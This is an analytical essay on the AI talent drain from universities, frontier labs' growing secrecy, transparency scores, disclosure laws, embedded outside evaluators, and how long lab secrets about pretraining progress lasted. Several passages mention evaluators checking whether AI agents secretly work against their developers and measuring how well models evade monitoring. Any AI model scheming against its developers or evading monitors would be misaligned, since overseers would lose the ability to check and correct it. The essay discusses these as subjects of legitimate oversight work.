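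The highest pay offers have gone far beyond the study's figures. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Meta had offered about $250 million over four years to a 24-year-old who had recently left a doctoral programme at the University of Washington. Few people get such offers, but they probably affect how much pay other students think they are giving up to do a doctorate. In *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, Schneier argues that universities should not try to match industry pay. Rich universities might be tempted to raise money for star salaries, perhaps from the same billionaires who back the technology companies. He would rather see AI used to help junior researchers who have few resources.

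Examples of recent departures from academia are easy to find, but the total is hard to count. Bharat Chandar of Stanford and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas wrote in September 2026 that friends and colleagues at both universities had left academic jobs. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how more and more AI safety research takes place at AI companies, or at non-profits that have more money than universities and can act faster.

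The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the latest year, according to Stanford HAI. People born abroad made up about 55% of the AI researchers in American industry between 2011 and 2021, so if companies can recruit fewer of them, they may try harder to hire from American universities.

Enrolment in American computer science programmes has also been falling since 2025, after years of rapid growth. Press coverage has linked the fall to the loss of entry-level programming jobs.

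The fall in enrolment doesn't mean that fewer people want to do AI research. Most computer science students never intended to, and many master's students were training for ordinary software jobs. Zucker's *AI Talent Frenzy Complicates How Universities Retain, Recruit Doctoral Students* reports that Naomi Saphra, a new professor at Boston University, was getting a great many emails from prospective doctoral students well before the deadline. The fall is more likely to hurt AI research indirectly, because universities often decide how many professors to hire by how many students a department teaches, and fewer undergraduates now could mean fewer doctoral applicants in three or four years.

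### The case for staying at a university

Chandar and Frazier considered joining AI companies but decided against it. Their premise is that knowledge of AI is a kind of power. Millions of people use AI, but only a small group has access to the best of it. Staff at OpenAI use models that are months ahead of the public ones, and the median researcher there has AI agents that do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day of human labour. The people and organisations that can use AI like this will become more productive, richer and more powerful.

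Chandar and Frazier call this concentration of expertise the "Silicon Tower", and it makes them worry about who will be left to govern AI. Universities also train the next group of independent experts, so the loss from each departure lasts for years.

Chandar and Frazier's own figures show that an academic who turns down a job at OpenAI gives up the better models and most of the help from agents. She may therefore understand the newest systems less well than the people she is supposed to check. An insider would understand them better but couldn't speak as freely. Chandar and Frazier study the economics and law of AI, so they can do good work with public models and public data, but someone who studies how to train models gives up more by staying at a university.

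Keeping some experts at universities probably matters more than keeping any particular one. A professor who leaves can reasonably expect her university to replace her. But if everyone reasons like that, there are fewer possible replacements, and each of them has the same offers from companies.

### What people take with them

Researchers who change jobs take with them tacit knowledge, which they use but have never written down. Suppose a professor's group has spent three years teaching small models to plan. Their papers describe what worked. The professor also remembers which ideas failed, which of her own results she never quite trusted, and which student could probably get the next version to work. If a company hires her, it learns all of this in a few weeks of conversation, while other universities can still read only the papers.

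In 2013, for example, Geoffrey Hinton sold the start-up that grew out of his Toronto lab to Google and moved there with Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, the graduate students who had built AlexNet with him. Anyone could read the AlexNet paper, but the three people who had made the method work were now at Google.

A researcher who returns to a university can also bring back general skills, such as how to organise a large experiment or recognise early that a training run is going wrong. Her contract forbids her to bring the company's code, data or recipe. She might save a student a year by steering them away from an idea that she saw fail, without saying where she saw it, though it is unclear whether this is acceptable if the failure is a trade secret. Her inside knowledge also becomes more outdated each month as her former colleagues keep learning.

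Akcigit and colleagues found that about 70% of those who left universities for industry stayed there for at least five years. The other 30% or so could have brought some knowledge back. That is a lot of people, but most of these moves happened before ChatGPT, and the share who return may be lower with today's pay.

A joint appointment lets someone work at a company and a university at once. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta often used to let established professors keep a part-time university post so they could continue teaching. Some professors told Fortune that such arrangements are as common as ever, while one at New York University thought competition for talent had made them rarer. In the census records, the share of AI academics with more than one job of any kind rose from 9.9% between 2001 and 2016 to 11.5%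 between 2017 and 2021. The records don't cover most consulting work.

A professor appointed jointly by a university and a company can test an idea on the company's chips and then tell students which questions are worth their time. But she has two employers to please, so she may prefer questions that interest the company, and she has to remember what she is free to discuss in a seminar.

Meta has sometimes offered a similar arrangement, letting students in London, Paris and Tel Aviv work in its research lab while taking a doctorate at a local university. Some people who came through this programme helped write the paper on Llama, Meta's first model of that name, according to Parekh in *AI*. Outsiders benefited too, because Meta published the paper and gave researchers access to the model. The arrangement would work less well at a company that keeps its methods secret. A doctoral student there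 might learn how to train a frontier model but couldn't describe those methods in a thesis, because universities normally make theses public.

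## What companies publish and what they must disclose

In 2017 Google's researchers published nearly everything about the transformer. Their paper gave the number and size of its layers, the training settings and the hardware. The training data were public collections of translated text, and the team put its code online. A capable student or any company competing with Google could rebuild the model.

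### From the transformer paper to embargoes

OpenAI became much more secretive between 2020 and 2023. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, training compute and mix of data, although the company didn't let others download the model. Its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 is about 100 pages long, but OpenAI left out the architecture, number of parameters, hardware, training compute, data and training method. The reasons it gave were "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

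Most of those 100 pages are test results and a discussion of risks. OpenAI also revealed that it had accurately predicted the model's pretraining loss from trial runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much compute. Other labs learned from this that small runs could be used to reliably predict the loss of a very large one, but not how OpenAI had set up its small runs.

Google DeepMind went on publishing for longer. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now" (quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025). According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind blocked some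 papers altogether, including ones that contained sensitive information about its Gemini models or compared Gemini unfavorably with its competitors.

According to Joshua Berkowitz's blog, DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year and that researchers learned early under the new process what they could publish. This doesn't contradict the staff, because holding back the 20 most valuable papers would hardly change the yearly total. But all these accounts come from one newspaper article, and nobody outside the company knows how many papers it has delayed or blocked.

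A six-month delay is bearable for most academics, since many journals take longer. Blocking a paper does more harm, because other researchers can't tell that anyone has done the work. Blocking unflattering comparisons would also bias the published record. If DeepMind published the tests where Gemini did better than its rivals and withheld the ones where it did worse, readers would think too highly of Gemini even if every paper were accurate.

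### Competition, safety and lawsuits

Companies give both commercial and safety reasons for secrecy. When OpenAI released GPT-4, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason, but that he expected safety to matter more later. DeepMind was also under commercial pressure, because investors worried that Google had lost its early lead to OpenAI. Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) describes the new rules as part of a turn from open research towards products.

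The safety argument against publishing a method is that it helps everyone, including people who want to misuse it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some information relevant to the company's safety work could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether companies keep a secret more for competition or for safety, because the same secret can serve both. A method that trains a good model with a third of the compute would help both rivals and reckless developers. But safety can't explain everything that companies withhold. Many also keep secret how much water a training run used and how much the people who labelled the data earned, neither of which would help anyone build a weapon.

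Companies may also withhold details of their training data to avoid lawsuits, though they seldom give this as a reason. Publishing a full list of the data would make it easier for future plaintiffs to build a case. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit about pirated books.

Companies are more willing to share safety research than other research. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing in general, but to make it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards. A company that publishes a method for catching dangerous behaviour loses few customers if a rival copies it, and the copying makes everyone a little safer.

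Publishing safety work can also help a company recruit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's good practices. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits do this, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. This works only if people outside Anthropic know about the practice.

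Labs also learn about safety from each other mainly through what they publish. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluation organisation METR, points out that competitors face social and legal difficulties in sharing detailed information privately. So they read each other's papers, risk reports and system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. But in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she finds that these rarely contain enough practical detail to be as useful as they could be. For example, a lab might learn that a competitor monitors its AI agents without learning enough to build the same monitor.

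It isn't always clear what counts as safety research. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early form of training on people's preferences, the method that DPO later simplified. They did it partly for safety, since it's hard to write down exactly what we want an AI system to do. Five years later, OpenAI used a version of the method to make ChatGPT a good product. A company that made a similar discovery now would have a commercial reason to keep it secret, even if the discovery came from its safety team.

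### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, is the best-known measure of how much companies disclose. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses. The researchers give each company one point for each of 100 criteria that its disclosures about its main model satisfy.

The most recent edition, from December 2025, has 34 indicators for what went into the model (such as data, labour and compute), 30 for the model itself and its release, and 36 for how people use it and what the company does about misuse. Several cover things a university group would want to know, such as how much compute the company used, including for experiments, and whether outsiders could replicate the data from the description.

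*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41 in 2025 (rounded down to 40 in the paper's summary).

| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
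| DeepSeek | – | 32 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | – | 26 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | – | 14 |
| xAI | – | 14 |

The average score fell 17 points, from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but about 11 of those points come from a change in which companies the researchers scored. The other 6 come from lower scores at the nine companies that appear in both years, whose average fell from about 55 to 49. The four newcomers averaged less than 22, which pulled the 2025 average down from 49 to 41. Five organisations that took part only in 2024 had raised that year's average from 55 to 58.

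Those 6 points are an average of very different changes. IBM and Writer, which makes AI for businesses, improved a lot. The other seven companies all lost points, almost 15 on average. OpenAI lost 14 points and Meta 29, while Anthropic lost only 5 and Google 6.

The indicators also changed. The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same 100, but the team added new ones for 2025 and raised the standard for several others, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). A company that disclosed as much as before could therefore have lost points. Measuring this effect would require scoring the 2024 disclosures against the new indicators. The tougher standard could easily account for a fall of 5 or 6 points, but probably not for Meta's fall of 29.

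The share of companies that agreed to send the team a report on their own practices also fell, from 74% of those contacted in 2024 to 30% in 2025. These reports make a big difference to the scores. In 2024 companies used them to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Anthropic and Mistral sent no report in 2025, so the researchers had to search for the information themselves. Some of Mistral's 37-point fall may be due only to the missing report. Outsiders still lose information when a company doesn't report, but less than if it had started to hide things it used to publish.

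There is some direct evidence that companies are disclosing less. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, disclosed the compute used to train its main model (6 × 10²³ FLOP), the energy used and the carbon emitted. In 2025 it disclosed none of the three, though it still had the third-highest score.

The low scores are more informative than the fall. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported, so an academic who reads that a model scored 90% on a test can't tell how many of the answers were in its training data.

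Companies with fewer secrets to protect tend to score higher. IBM isn't trying to build the most capable model, and it sells to businesses, which often want to know what is in a product before they buy it. On average, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points for disclosing what went into their models as the other companies did. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have more valuable methods to protect. Wan and colleagues see their middling scores as a sign that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing result but have no reason to aim for a very good one.

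The AI Index covers more models but uses a simpler measure, whether the training code was released. According to its 2026 edition, companies and universities released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without that code. The other 15 weren't necessarily easy to reproduce, because reproducing a model takes more than its code. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba had all released open-weight models, but they averaged only about 30 in the Transparency Index.

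### What the law requires

The law requires companies to disclose some things. Securities law applies to any company that sells shares to the public, so anyone can read in Anthropic's prospectus how much it has promised to spend on compute. AI laws mostly concern risk, and under them companies give the most sensitive information to officials.

The main law in California is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which came into force in January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Whenever they release a new model of that size, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessment. University researchers can read both documents, but the companies may remove trade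 secrets and anything that would endanger security.

SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. Normally every three months, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using these models. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so university researchers can't request them. Companies must also report serious safety incidents to the office. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly account of the incidents that combines the information and leaves out the companies' names.

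Officials learn about danger from these summaries, but a company could comply fully without explaining how it trained the model. It may not even have to report on some very good models. The law counts the compute used in reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, but Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP in total, so those models could fall outside the rules unless the company chooses to include them.

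The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP could pose a risk to society as a whole. The rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

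A company that follows the code fills in a form for each model that lists its architecture, training compute, energy use and data sources. The form covers much of what OpenAI left out of its GPT-4 report, but it isn't public. The European Commission's AI Office can request it, and businesses that build products on the model receive part of it. For the most powerful models, the company must also send the AI Office a report on risks and safety tests. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential.

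University researchers get less. The AI Act requires every company to publish a summary of its training data, but the summary describes much of the data only in general terms. The code also asks signatories to publish a shortened version of their safety reports where this would help reduce the risks.

More usefully, companies that follow the code must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most powerful released models, and publish their criteria for choosing the evaluators. A university group could apply, but it would be examining models already on sale. European rules mostly don't apply to a model that a company keeps to itself.

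The code doesn't seem to have led any company to publish a recipe, but it may have had a small effect on openness. Companies that signed it scored slightly higher on the Transparency Index than those that didn't, mostly because they disclosed more about how people use their models and what uses they allow. But companies that were already more willing to disclose may simply have been more likely to sign.

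### Outside investigators

Some companies have started to let outside investigators see much more than officials do. In February and March 2026, METR ran its first exercise of this kind with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, assessing the risk that AI agents inside the companies would act against their developers. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies removed almost nothing that mattered to its conclusions.

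METR then spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, with a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed staff about 15 times and studied internal data on test results, training compute, the number of employees and how they used AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let the team use its models for free.

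METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It discloses that Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, to reveal that Anthropic had made cuts and to list the important evidence it couldn't discuss. It found some of the missing evidence hard even to describe without giving away what Anthropic wanted to hide.

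The difference in subject probably explains much of the contrast with the earlier exercise. An outsider can judge whether an agent misbehaves without learning how to train a better one. But evidence about why a lab's research is speeding up is also evidence about how the lab does research. University researchers would like to know that most, and a competitor could use it.

METR's stay also showed how a public document can differ from a private one. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures from the private report to calculate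 that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

The public sentence was true, but it would also have been true if the figure had been 1.2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this risk. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. A university researcher who had read only the public version in August would have had little reason to suspect this.

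Anthropic has since promised to go further. In October it began to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. It is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with several other organisations. Evaluators should have relevant expertise, own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially. They will also check some of the figures Anthropic now publishes about itself, such as how much of its research is done by AI systems and how well its staff can oversee those systems.

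OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. The other two groups are Transluce, a non-profit research lab, and Goodfire, an interpretability company whose findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The groups can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records, depending on what they need.

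Apollo's terms with OpenAI limit what Apollo can publish. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can publish what an OpenAI employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also makes it harder to publish researchers' tacit knowledge, such as which ideas failed and why.

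The writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and thinks OpenAI chose good evaluators. But in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that the agreements fall short of a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In September, Altman pledged to give evaluators the same level of access as employees, whereas these groups see only what OpenAI has agreed to show them for a particular assessment.

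Neither company has named a university as an evaluator. A professor could perhaps join an evaluator temporarily, but would then have to keep the company's secrets too. Other academics can read only the published reports. Cotra thinks this "massive information asymmetry" keeps outside scientists from participating properly in debates about safety standards. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that readers can judge both the evidence and the evaluators. Six weeks after she made this argument, her organisation had to publish its report on Anthropic without most of its best evidence.

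### What outsiders should measure

Better access would help most if labs also agreed on what to measure. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measures. Each lab would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan replied in December that labs rarely share this kind of data, and published Anthropic's data.

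He also warned that loss alone would be misleading because it leaves out everything a model learns in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, but scored 137 on Anthropic's combined measure of ability, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. A company could also make its loss look worse without making the model less capable, for example by changing how it trains. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that Kaplan also wants labs to track how capable a model is once training is complete, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

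Outsiders could measure the first two on a released model. For an internal model, they would need access to it, and to check how much AI speeds up research they would also need the company's records. Kaplan thinks his measures would work well alongside Amodei's proposals, which include a law requiring frontier labs to admit embedded evaluators. Evaluators now work inside these companies by invitation, and such a law would give them a right to be there. University researchers would benefit only from what the evaluators could publish, so they would gain little if the law let companies remove as much as Anthropic did in November.

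## How long past secrets lasted

Embedded evaluators often can't publish what a company wants to hide, so outsiders still have to guess how much it knows that they don't. Past secrets help because in several cases we know roughly when people inside a company learned something and when everyone else did, so we can estimate the disclosure lag.

### AI companies' secrets since 2022

The inside dates below are the earliest that the evidence supports, so some of the true lags are probably longer.

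| What insiders knew | Kind of knowledge | Known inside | How outsiders learned it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large models were too big for the amount of text they read | Recipe | Before March 2022 | DeepMind published it, March 2022 | Unknown |
| How good GPT-4 was | Ability | August 2022 | OpenAI released it, March 2023 | 7 months |
| How OpenAI trained GPT-4 | Recipe | August 2022 | OpenAI hasn't published it | Over 4 years so far |
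| Training a model to reason at length works | That a result exists | By November 2023 | OpenAI released o1-preview, September 2024 | At least 10 months |
| How to train such a model | Recipe | By November 2023 | DeepSeek published a recipe, January 2025 | At least 14 months |
| A model could reach gold-medal level at the mathematics olympiad | Ability | July 2025 | OpenAI announced it, July 2025 | Days |
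| How good Claude Mythos Preview was | Ability | About March 2026 | Anthropic published test results, April 2026 | 1 month |
| OpenAI's pretraining was improving much faster | That a result exists | After February 2026 | OpenAI published its losses, November 2026 | Up to 9 months |
| How good Anthropic's August internal model was | Ability | August 2026 | Anthropic published its score, December 2026 | 3–4 months |
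| Certain weaknesses in cryptography | Details of a result | Before December 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic have withheld them | Still secret |

Companies were fairly quick to disclose what their models could do, because they have to show a model's abilities to sell it. They took longer to disclose their methods, and still haven't disclosed some of them.

The oldest case concerns whether a lab should spend its compute on a bigger model or on more training text. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University, led by Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic, recommended mostly a bigger model. They calculated that a lab with ten times the compute should make its model 5.5 times as big and train it on 1.8 times as much text. In March 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They found that size and text should grow equally, by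 about 3.2 times each for the same tenfold increase. Their 70-billion-parameter model beat one four times its size trained with about the same compute.

People at OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly worked this out already. There is no reliable date for their discovery, and it's easy to claim you knew something first after somebody else has published it. But if they did know, publishing it would have helped the more than a thousand researchers working on BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, with time on a French public supercomputer. They started the final run 18 days before DeepMind's paper came out. After reading it, they added 25 billion tokens, for a total of 366 billion, but it was too late to change the model's size. By DeepMind's rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter, they should have used the same compute to train a model of about 57 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens.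 They would have needed to collect much more text, but they could have planned for that.

OpenAI never kept GPT-4 completely secret. It finished training the model in August 2022 and showed it to Bill Gates in September. More than 50 outside experts tested it, and Microsoft added it to the Bing search engine five weeks before the companies confirmed that Bing was using GPT-4.

Competitors took longer to match GPT-4 than the public took to find out about it. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 stayed at the top of its capabilities index for roughly a year after release. The longest lead since then, o1's, lasted a little over three months. For about a year and a half, including the seven months before release, OpenAI had a better model than any competitor offered. The index compares released models, so a competitor could have caught up sooner in private.

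News of OpenAI's work on reasoning models first leaked in November 2023, when Reuters reported that staff had written to the company's board about a discovery called Q*, which could solve school-level mathematics problems. People outside spent months guessing what it was. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. It hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Outsiders could see that the approach worked, but they had no method for reproducing it until DeepSeek published one in January 2025. That date marks when outsiders had a working method, which may differ from the one OpenAI used.

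It isn't obvious how much the rumour should count. A research manager at a competing company could reasonably have moved a few people onto reasoning because of it, but a doctoral student with only one project to choose would have been taking a big risk by doing the same.

OpenAI announced its mathematics-olympiad result within days of the competition. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, wrote at the time that people at a frontier lab usually know what the best models can do months before anyone else, but that this result had surprised even many of his colleagues. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. With a competitor so close, OpenAI would have gained little by waiting. But it withheld the model and didn't explain how the model had been trained.

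Similarly, outsiders soon had test results for Claude Mythos Preview, but most people had to wait until June for a comparable model, Claude Fable 5.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, gave the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 onwards, including one unreleased model. Pachocki acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but he thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Outsiders therefore have the figures because of a debate about slowing AI down, without which OpenAI might well have kept them secret.

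OpenAI measured the models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. You show the model some text, look up the probability it gave to the token that really came next, and take the natural logarithm. You do this for every token, average the results and reverse the sign:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

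Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the correct first token, and n is the number of tokens. A perfect predictor scores 0, and a model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half scores 0.693.

GPT-4o, from May 2024, scored 0.904, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, scored 0.761, and the internal model scored 0.732. These scores mean the models typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40%, 47% and 48%. The differences matter more than their size suggests, because any decent model already gets easy tokens right, such as a closing bracket. Most of the remaining gains are in tokens that are hard to predict without understanding what the code does.

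In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plotted the loss of 13 models by release date and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year before the bend and by 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. Getting from GPT-4o's score to GPT-6.2 Astra's would take six and a half years at the old rate and eleven months at the new one. The researchers left the internal model out of the fit, so the result doesn't depend on it.

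A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, and only a few models came out after February. The ratio is also sensitive to small changes in the older slope, because that slope is so close to zero. If it had been 0.035 a year instead of 0.022, the speed-up would have been about 4.5-fold. METR's range is four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

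The data have problems too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's held-out sample is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out. He also mentions a worry about tokens, which became longer on average from GPT-4o onwards because OpenAI used a larger vocabulary. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI didn't correct for this, the chart hides some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and makes the later speed-up look bigger than it was.

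The choice of text could also matter. If OpenAI put more code into its training data in 2026, its models would improve faster at predicting code than at predicting other text. The horizontal axis shows release dates, so if OpenAI also started releasing models sooner after training them, the same progress would appear to take fewer months.

None of these objections seems big enough to make the bend disappear, since even the low end of METR's range is a fourfold speed-up. But "seven times" is only a rough figure, and it applies to prediction, not usefulness. The two broad measures of ability that METR checked, Epoch AI's index and METR's own, had no bend at the same point. In a later note, which METR describes as less reviewed than its reports, three of its researchers suggested that this could be because models also differ in how well they use a long output to work on a problem. Improvements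 in that can raise test scores while the loss hardly moves, so ability could have grown steadily even though progress in pretraining was uneven.

### What outsiders had believed

By the end of 2024, many people thought that pretraining was running out of improvements. Raschka had kept replying that it was boring but not finished, and he took OpenAI's chart as confirmation. The chart also gives the other side some support. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 scored hardly better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from training done after pretraining. The people who thought pretraining had stalled were roughly right about OpenAI, but wrong if they thought it couldn't start improving again.

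In April 2026 Epoch AI found an acceleration in AI progress in three of its four measures, starting around the time reasoning models appeared. This was a sensible conclusion from tests of finished models. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined measure of ability, as Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. But nobody could learn from the same tests that OpenAI's pretraining had just begun to improve again.

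About a month later, Todd concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell. Mythos might be the start of an acceleration, but it was a single data point, and it might have come from an unusually large increase in compute that Anthropic couldn't repeat. Todd had to judge from benchmark results, revenue, chip prices and reports of researchers' productivity, although OpenAI by then had at least one much better number.

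In *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the November figures didn't reveal much, because the jump fits what people already knew. It was common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, around March 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a new model called Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI had fixed its problems, it could apply all that research together and use chips it couldn't exploit before. That would produce a steep fall for a while, even if AI had not sped up the research.

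gw offers this as the explanation to beat rather than a proven one, and it's a good candidate. It is less convincing as evidence that there was no secret. Once you have seen the curve, it is easy to pick out the public remark that matches it. In the spring there were plenty of other optimistic remarks by AI executives to choose from, and Todd, a careful reader of the evidence, couldn't tell. Brockman's description also gave no idea of how far the loss had fallen, or that it would keep falling until November.

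If gw is right, some of the secrets are older than the bend, because OpenAI would have known the individual methods for up to two years before it combined them in a model. The lag for those methods would then be much longer than nine months, and it has not ended, because OpenAI published the losses without the methods. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would at least separate the effect of bigger runs from the effect of better methods.

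A limit on pretraining loss, which Pachocki has proposed, could make such delays normal. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that companies would still have a reason to look for better methods, even if the limit kept them from using what they found. The unused methods would pile up inside the company, where someone could leak or steal them. University researchers could then learn even less from public models about what the companies knew. If the company later broke the limit, or the other labs agreed to relax it, it could catch up very quickly. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, but would add a limit on algorithmic progress.

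Companies would also have a reason to make their losses look worse than they are. Larsen and colleagues imagine an excellent model that never uses the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so its log-perplexity is infinite. An auditor would notice that trick at once, but might miss a subtler one without reading the company's training code and data. There is no limit to evade yet, so this isn't a strong reason to doubt the published curves.

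### Anthropic's three internal models

Kaplan published Anthropic's curve 12 days after OpenAI published its own. A few outsiders may have seen similar figures earlier. Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin, who had no inside information but strongly suspected that the unredacted version of METR's October report on Anthropic contained such figures. If he was right, METR knew the figures but couldn't disclose them.

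The curve starts with Claude 1 in March 2023, at 0.313, and its end includes three models Anthropic has not released. The scores in the table are from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and 机器之心 reports both sets of figures. Its article dates Fable 5.2 to September in one place, but Anthropic released that model on 9 November.

| Model | Date (2026) | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
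|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | November | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Outsiders can rarely measure a company's private lead, but these numbers let them. Measured by ability, the August internal model was ahead for about a month, until Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which was better. The September internal model was further ahead, and Fable 5.2 still hadn't matched it in November. Measured by pretraining loss, no public model matched the August model for about three months. These leads are in the same range as Shlegeris's estimate of 2.5 months, although he was estimating the value of inside information rather than the age of a model.

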